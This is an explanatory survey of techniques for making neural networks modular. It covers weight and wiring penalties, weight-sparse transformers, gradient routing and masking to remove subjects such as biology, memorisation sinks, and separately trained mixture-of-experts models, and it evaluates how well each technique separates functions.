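A weight that affects all five rules equally scores 0, one that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that affects a single rule scores 1. A layer's modularity score is the average score of its more important weights, with weights that have larger effects counting for more.

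Without a penalty, the median scores for the weights into the three hidden layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 by the slope estimate. A weak penalty raised the deepest layer's score to 0.481, and a penalty five times as strong raised it to 0.883, which is about the score of a weight with 95% of its effect on one rule and 5% on another. Doubling the stronger penalty gave 0.874. At every penalty strength, the first layer stayed largely shared, and the second layer scored between the first and the deepest.

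A penalty on squared weights did less. At the same nominal strength, the deeper layers were less specialised, and more weights were selected for a rule but preserved its accuracy less well. A weak cross-connection with weight $v$ shows why. Suppose the loss near zero is $\tfrac12 v^2 - 0.03v$, so that training without a penalty would set $v$ to 0.03. Adding $0.05|v|$ keeps the weight at exactly zero, because moving away from zero would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss. Adding $0.05v^2$ changes the total very little near zero, so the weight settles at about 0.027.

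However, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights can't identify the right inputs when several carry the same information. In the network trained on yellow moons and red hearts, the intended weights of 1 and 0 have the same absolute sum as the mixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the shape input is three times as large, using shape alone gives the smallest sum. Shi and colleagues prove in a simplified linear model that the penalty finds the right weights for each rule, but the proof assumes that the needed inputs are different enough from the others to be told apart.

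### What the five rules can lose

The score of 0.883 is an estimate from slopes, but Shi and colleagues also tested the trend directly by setting individual weights to zero. The scores of the two deeper layers again rose with the penalty and then levelled off. However, 0.883 is the score of the layer next to the output units, and the designers had already divided those units by rule. The early layers still served several rules, and this sharing may be useful because four of the five rules use $a$.

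Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights important to one rule and deleted all the network's other weights. With the stronger penalty, accuracy on that rule stayed close to that of the full network, while accuracy on the other rules fell. They got similar results with logical rules, pictures of digits and a small transformer.

The retained weights are therefore nearly enough to compute their rule. The drop in performance on the other rules is much weaker evidence of separation. Each output weight affects only one rule, so keeping only one rule's weights means deleting every output weight the other rules use, and they would fail even in a completely mixed network. A better test would be to delete one rule's weights from the hidden layers alone and check whether the network can still compute the other four.

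The rules also remained coupled during training. When Shi and colleagues gave $a^2$ or $b^2$ five times as much weight in the loss, that rule became more accurate and average accuracy on the other rules fell. Weighting multiplication more heavily instead improved accuracy on all five rules.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much the penalty hurts performance, because the main results give accuracy relative to the full network trained with the same penalty. Any drop in the full network's own accuracy would not show up in those results.

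### Short connections

Selection for fewer or shorter connections made evolved networks more modular, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the idea to gradient descent. They gave every unit a position on a plane and added

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

to the loss, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the units that the weight $w_{ij}$ connects. Gradient descent can shrink long connections but can't move units closer together. The method therefore also swaps the positions of two units in a layer whenever this shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's outputs unchanged. As *Growing Brains* (2023) explains, a network that already performs well might otherwise keep its long connections.

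In one test with two formulas, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, the network split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs of its own formula. When three formulas had terms in common, one layer was left with three active units, one for each shared term, so the penalty allowed reuse as well as separation.

These gains came with some loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On a formula that needs an intermediate result, the error rose about elevenfold, though only from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

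Modules that look separate in a network's wiring don't always have different functions. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 59, three clearly separate modules appeared in the wiring. All three contributed to the same answer, so removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module.

A length penalty seems to keep making the wiring more modular at strengths where other penalties have stopped doing so. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) compared several kinds of network over 20 random starts. Modularity rose steadily with the strength of the length penalty, but in the other networks it peaked at lower strengths. As in the addition example, we can't tell from a higher modularity score what the modules do.

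### Rewarding clusters directly

A designer can also divide the units into groups beforehand and reward the network for keeping its connections inside them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside the groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

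They added a term to the loss that favours a high $C$ and usually used four groups. The term penalizes connections between groups but not putting several functions in one group. Two complete copies of the weather network, one in each group, would therefore get a perfect score.

In an image classifier trained for clusters, some groups were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a particular class, such as trucks. But the groups in an ordinary network specialised in classes too, and training for clusters didn't increase this specialisation. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the added term, and the model performed worse with it. They also ran GPT-2, an older language model, with only one group active in one layer. After training for clusters, for about 80% of the test samples,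 no single group was enough.

The method did make circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the image classifier until only those needed for one class remained. On average, these circuits contained 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The term acted on only 1,024 of about 271,000 connections, so losing those connections can't explain the difference. Training must have changed how the rest of the network computed its answers. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they can still overlap.

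### One weight in a thousand

OpenAI researchers have tried a much stricter limit on connections in transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit gradually, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity, so that about one value in four was nonzero where they applied this limit.

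The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it while every other part stayed fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit in an early layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

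Researchers can also use such a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model chose between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, which measured how deeply a list was nested. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model choose wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

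Deleting a circuit's parts severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the right parts, but separation also requires that the deletion leave other tasks intact. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the other 32 presumably matter for other code, and Gao and colleagues found that some parts had more than one meaning across the full range of training text.

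*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of these models, reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An engineer might therefore understand a weight but be unable to change it for one function without affecting others.

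Sparsity greatly reduces a model's capability. For a given total number of weights, including the zeros, a sparser model predicts code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its predictions and simplifies its circuits, but the zeros still take up computation during training. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with a million nonzero weights has a billion weights in total, and the training method computes slopes for all of them. Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and use, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

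They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small translators at each layer that convert one model's activity into the other's. The results are preliminary. If the method works, an engineer could use the sparse model to study a behaviour of the dense one, but the dense model's functions would stay as mixed as before.

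## Can separate training or blocked gradients keep functions apart?

Blocking gradients can confine much of a function to chosen weights, which a designer can then delete with moderate harm to the rest of the network. To do this, the designer has to label a good share of the data from which the network learns the function. Training parts on separate data gives a firmer guarantee about which weights a dataset has affected. With either method, a part can still learn something other than the function its designer intended.

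### What a stop-gradient blocks

A stop-gradient passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when backpropagation computes the slopes. If a designer places one between two modules, the second module still receives the first one's output, but the second module's errors no longer change the first one's weights.

In the X-ray model, the slope of the joint loss with respect to the bone-spur score $s$, for an X-ray with a narrowed gap and no spur, was

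$$2\left(s - \tfrac12\right) + 2\lambda s$$

The first term comes from the grade and pushes the score away from its correct value of 0. A stop-gradient on the score removes this term, so the score stays at 0. Both parts can train at the same time, and the first part learns just as it would in sequential training. However, the grade is still always half a point off, as it is in sequential training.

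The first part can still learn an unwanted function from its own data. A colour module trained on yellow moons and red hearts comes to depend on shape, with or without a stop-gradient at its output, because shape predicts its labels as well as colour does.

Blocking a part's gradient also leaves its effect on the output in place. Suppose two parts' contributions, $g$ and $m$, add up to the output, and the designer lets ordinary text train only $g$. If $m$ contributes 0.3 to an ordinary example whose right answer is 1, training sets $g$ to 0.7. Deleting $m$ then leaves an answer of 0.7, although no ordinary example changed $m$. To avoid this, the designer has to switch $m$ off while $g$ trains.

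### Choosing which weights an example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned the stop-gradient into a general method for deciding which data may change which weights. Backpropagation computes the slope for a quantity $v$ by adding up the slopes of everything that $v$ feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a factor $\alpha$ that the designer chooses:

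$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over the quantities $u$ that $v$ feeds directly, and $i$ is the training example. A factor of 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The factors don't change the forward pass.

In the weather network, the errors of both outputs reached the weight $w_1$ through unit $h_1$ and gave it a slope of 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. If we set $\alpha$ to 0 on the path from B, the slope becomes 1.0, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.10 instead of 0.06. Output B still depends on $h_1$, so this change lowers B by another 0.10, and B's other weights have to make up for that.

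Cloud and colleagues usually mask whole groups of units at a few layers, with one mask for each kind of data. If $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient and $m$ is 0 or 1, they replace a unit's value $h$ with

$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

This always equals $h$, but it passes a gradient only when $m$ is 1.

Cloud and colleagues first tested an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Digits 0–4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5–9 only the other 16. Separating the digits this way is hard because an autoencoder trained on only one set can rebuild the other quite well. They therefore also penalised the absolute size of the 32 numbers, so that each half would stay near zero on digits it didn't need to encode. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every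 0–4, so the second half lacked most of the information about those digits.

### Why unlabelled examples follow labelled ones

If a designer can label all the data that teach an unwanted function, she could also leave them out of training. Gradient routing has an advantage when she can label only some of them.

When the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues let the prediction error train only one coordinate of the activity in the middle layers of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted training for those words. They call this absorption. The labelled examples, here those with "California" as the next word, build something useful in the chosen weights, which also helps to predict similar unlabelled examples. That leaves less error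 to train other weights to do the same thing.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let a removable part contribute $r$ and the rest of the network $c$, and suppose that an unwanted function requires $r + c = 1$. Half of the examples are labelled and train only $r$, while the others train both. If each contribution is a single weight starting at zero, $r$ receives twice as much training as $c$, and the rest of the network learns a third of the function. If each contribution is instead a product of two weights that all start at 0.01, the removable part's lead compounds, as in the race between pathways, and the rest learns only 1% of the function, or 14% if only a fifth of the examples are labelled. If the designer had deleted the labelled half and trained on the remainder, the rest of the network would have learned the whole function.

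Absorption happens only if the removable part is active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, in which one expert processes only the labelled data and another processes everything else. When labels were missing, the second expert learned the function meant for the first from the unlabelled examples, so deleting the first expert did not remove it.

### Deleting the chosen weights

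Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories. They wanted it to do badly on the fifth of stories that mention forests or trees. They added units to some layers, routed selected words of the labelled forest stories to those units during training, and then deleted the units. A few more training steps on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

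Routing removed more than filtering did when labels were incomplete, but filtering resisted relearning best when they were complete. The routed model was also worse at ordinary stories, and routing more data made it worse still.

Their larger test shows why damage to other functions matters. In a model of 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69 but raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, so the deletion alone failed the standard of double dissociation. After 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on virology and only 0.03 above it on web text. The chosen units had therefore held some virology knowledge, along with much that the model needed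 for other text.

### A stricter mask

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. They block the slopes of the weights themselves instead of the signal that passes through the units. Blocking the signal also distorts the slopes in earlier layers, and it leaves some weights open, namely those that carry the masked units' values onward. They also switch the removable weights off on some of the ordinary data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. For the removal of biology, training went as follows:

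| Training data | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable ones | The rest |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first experiment removed Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, the removable weights belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other units. The measure of how much Spanish reached the rest of the network was the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to do equally well. When 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled, the model without its removable weights did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With a filter, the figure would be 100% by definition, because the model would train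 on all the unlabelled text.

The share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It shrank as model size increased, which is encouraging, but the models were all very small and covered only an eightfold range of sizes, starting at 8 million parameters. The trend is therefore weak evidence about what happens in large models.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They ran Spanish test stories through the trained model without any masks and measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights. Spanish would mostly have changed the removable weights, relative to their size, and English would mostly have changed the others. But Spanish would have changed those other weights only slightly less than English would. Since they stored little Spanish, the size of an update is evidently a poor measure of what the model learns from it.

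### Filtering, masking and unlearning

The same researchers then trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. One filter dropped the biology articles. A stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are likely to contain more biology. They compared the two filters with their mask and with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of the unwanted text.

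In the table, a loss of 95% means an ordinary model reached the same performance after 5% of its training. The last column gives the amount of biology text it took to restore the model's biology performance to that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on neighbouring subjects | Loss on other subjects | Biology text to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
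| Filter: biology and neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Mask | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| Unlearning after training | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on more text about those subjects. The mask removed the most biology. It hurt performance on neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the simple filter did. Some of this harm is unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology.

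Unlearning after training was by far the easiest to undo. The difference between the mask and the filters is smaller than it looks in the table, because the masked model also had somewhat lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match that ability, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the model with the simple filter. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

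Whether a mask or a filter is preferable depends on the labels. Across a range of simulated labelling errors in the Spanish test, the mask removed more of the model's Spanish ability than a filter did, unless the labels caught every Spanish story. Catching nearly all the relevant texts can mean flagging many harmless ones too. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant texts, but 56% of the texts it flagged were harmless, and using it as a filter meant dropping over 8% of the training data. A mask can still use the harmless texts, although the rest of the network learns less from them. In most of these tests, the mask also reduced general ability more than the filter did.

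Calling this separation is also questionable because the masked Wikipedia model was already bad at biology before anyone deleted the removable weights, with a loss of 85%. Much of the biology was missing because the network never learned it. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and left some of the remaining weights unmasked, the loss on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. That model had learned biology and an engineer could remove it, though less completely than with the original masking.

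### Several removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models in which each layer has a core that is always active and a small, removable module for each of several subjects. A text on virology also activates the virology module. It always trains that module, but it trains the core only with a probability that the designer sets. Some ordinary batches also activate a randomly chosen module, so that the core works equally well with and without it.

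An 800-million-parameter model was tested with four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The core was trained with probability one half, so the method gives up strict confinement in exchange for competence, as the relaxed version of Shilov and colleagues' mask does. With complete labels, it kept and removed subjects about as well as separate filtered models did. It was also about as resistant as they were to relearning from about half a million tokens, while relearning undid most of the effect of a method that unlearns after training. A user can switch on any combination of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 different models.

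A model can still partly predict text on a subject that has been removed. Roland and colleagues score performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. When half of the training data had no labels, the score on unwanted subjects was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering. So even with removable modules, the model predicted virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Much of predicting such text is predicting English, which filtering doesn't remove either. In larger models, more of the progress depends on the subject itself, so the score on removed subjects fell with size for both methods in tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

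Another way to get removable parts is to train the core on ordinary data, freeze it, and then train a small adapter for each subject. Training an adapter then cannot change the core. Roland and colleagues found that adapters did about as well as their modules when all the labels were present. When half of the labels were missing, adapters did as badly as filtering, because the core had already learned from the unlabelled texts. Adapters also interfered with each other when several were active at once, but the modules did not. Roland and colleagues don't know why. Two adapters may each learn a correction that both subjects need. For example, each might add 1 to some value for scientific prose, so together they add 2.

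These models had only learned to predict text, so it is unknown whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not applied the method to any of its production models.

Other researchers have started with models that were already trained. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes gradients into adapters on frozen models of up to 32 billion parameters, which the researchers believe is the largest use of the method so far. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a version for mixture-of-experts models that already contain hazardous knowledge. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only a removable set, and ordinary text runs without that set. The shared layers stay frozen, but both kinds of text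 train the router. The researchers expect the original experts to gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because nothing in the ordinary text reinforces it.

### Isolating memorised text

The tests so far concern whole subjects. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, asked whether a network can learn general skills from a repeated text while keeping the memorised wording separate from those skills. They trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. Then they tried to remove the memorised stories by finding and deleting the units most responsible for them.

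Removing the units worked poorly with two standard ways of finding them. Either the stories remained or the model became worse at new ones. In a second model, the repeated items included strings of random words, which were easier to remove without harming the model. Natural stories draw on the same knowledge of language as other stories, so the model is less likely to store them separately. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that stores a memorised example separately from general features. As in the colour network, it reaches a solution with small weights, which reuses the features the network already has.

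They next tried strict masking, in which the repeated stories changed only one set of units and all other stories changed only the rest. The model generalised worse than an ordinary one even with every unit in place, since most of its units learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation units made it generalise even worse, and the harm grew as training went on, because the other units had come to rely on them, as $g$ relied on $m$ in the earlier sum. These findings are compatible with Shilov and colleagues' results, because their mask switches the removable weights off on part of the ordinary data, and the strict mask didn't.

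Memorisation sinks avoid both faults. In the small experiments, 70% of the units in each layer's feedforward part are always active and learn from all the training data. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each story has an identifying number that selects the same 30% of the pool every time the story appears. All the sinks are deleted after training.

The shared units can memorise a story, but they tend to lose its exact wording between repetitions because training on thousands of other stories changes them in the meantime. Each sink is switched off for about 70% of those stories, so it keeps more of what it has stored. Once the sinks can reproduce the wording, little error is left to train the shared units to reproduce it again. General skills survive in the shared units because many stories reinforce them.

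Without its sinks, the small model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text. In these models, the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

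So isolating memorisation during training worked better than removing it afterwards on the same kind of text, though much of the memorisation stayed in the shared units. The method also depends on recognising repetitions. It still worked when the identifying number was wrong in 10% of cases, but much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a deliberate attack could still extract the stories.

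### Training one module after another

A designer can also avoid shared gradients by giving each module its own objective and training the modules in turn. In concept bottleneck models, sequential training raised the error in classifying birds from about 20% to 24%. The increase can be smaller if the first module's objective suits the second module well.

*Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (Duan, Yu and Príncipe, 2020) derives such an objective for image classifiers. The last module applies a fixed nonlinear function to its input and takes a weighted sum of the results. It can separate two classes most easily if the nonlinear function gives very different outputs for examples of one class and examples of the other. The first module can therefore be trained to make pairs of images from different classes as dissimilar as possible, by a measure that depends on the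 nonlinear function but not on the last module's weights. The engineer then freezes the first module and trains the last one.

For two modules and two classes, Duan and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the same minimum of the loss as training both modules together. They report that its accuracy on two standard sets of small images compared favourably with that of end-to-end training. On one of them, CIFAR-10, the last module needed only ten labelled images to reach 94.88%, against 94.93% with all 50,000, so nearly all the learning needed to separate the classes had already happened in the first module.

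This is good evidence that a network can perform well without gradients passing between its modules, but it doesn't show that the modules have different functions. Both modules serve a single classification task, and the first one's objective rewards any feature that separates the classes, including the blue background that distinguishes airplanes from other things. The engineer can still test the first module by itself. Duan and colleagues used their objective to estimate, without further training, how useful a finished module would be for a new task.

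### Experts trained apart and joined later

Separate training can also divide a model by data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let several organisations contribute to one language model without sharing their texts. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each organisation copies this model's feedforward layers to make an expert, and trains only the copy on its own data. The original layers stay frozen but active beside the copy, so every expert learns to work with the same original layers.

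The finished experts go into one mixture-of-experts model. A router normally learns by comparing all experts on all data, which is impossible here. Instead, each organisation trains one row of the router's weights, which scores how well its own expert suits a token compared with the public one. Joining the experts then only requires stacking these rows. Shi and colleagues also subtract a little from each new expert's score, because training never compared the new experts with each other. They can then tune the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

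They compared the result with experts trained together on all the data. These scores are for four experts, covering public text, mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of eight groups of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Trained apart, without the frozen partner | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |
| Trained apart, with the frozen partner and router tuning | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
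| Trained together, equal computation, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Trained together, equal data, twice the computation | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

At equal computation, separate training did slightly better on average. With equal data, joint training was ahead by 3.7 points, though it used twice the computation. Separation reduced performance most on code, where the merged model scored below the 22.4 that the code expert had reached alone, so it didn't make full use of that expert. Training each expert with the frozen partner mattered far more than any detail of the router. Experts trained without it became too different to work well in one network, just as layers from two weather networks don't work well together if they store the same information in different directions.

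Deleting an expert guarantees that its organisation's data have no effect on the remaining experts, because those data never changed them. No form of masking can guarantee this. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a larger model with eight experts, the model became worse at writing news, and its other abilities hardly changed.

However, the guarantee covers only the data, and a model can still have the ability which that data teaches. The researchers removed news articles from the public model's training text, but the model still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model with eight experts. Most of what a model needs to write news is also in other text. A designer who wants to remove an ability therefore has to know every dataset that teaches it, and separate training doesn't identify those datasets.
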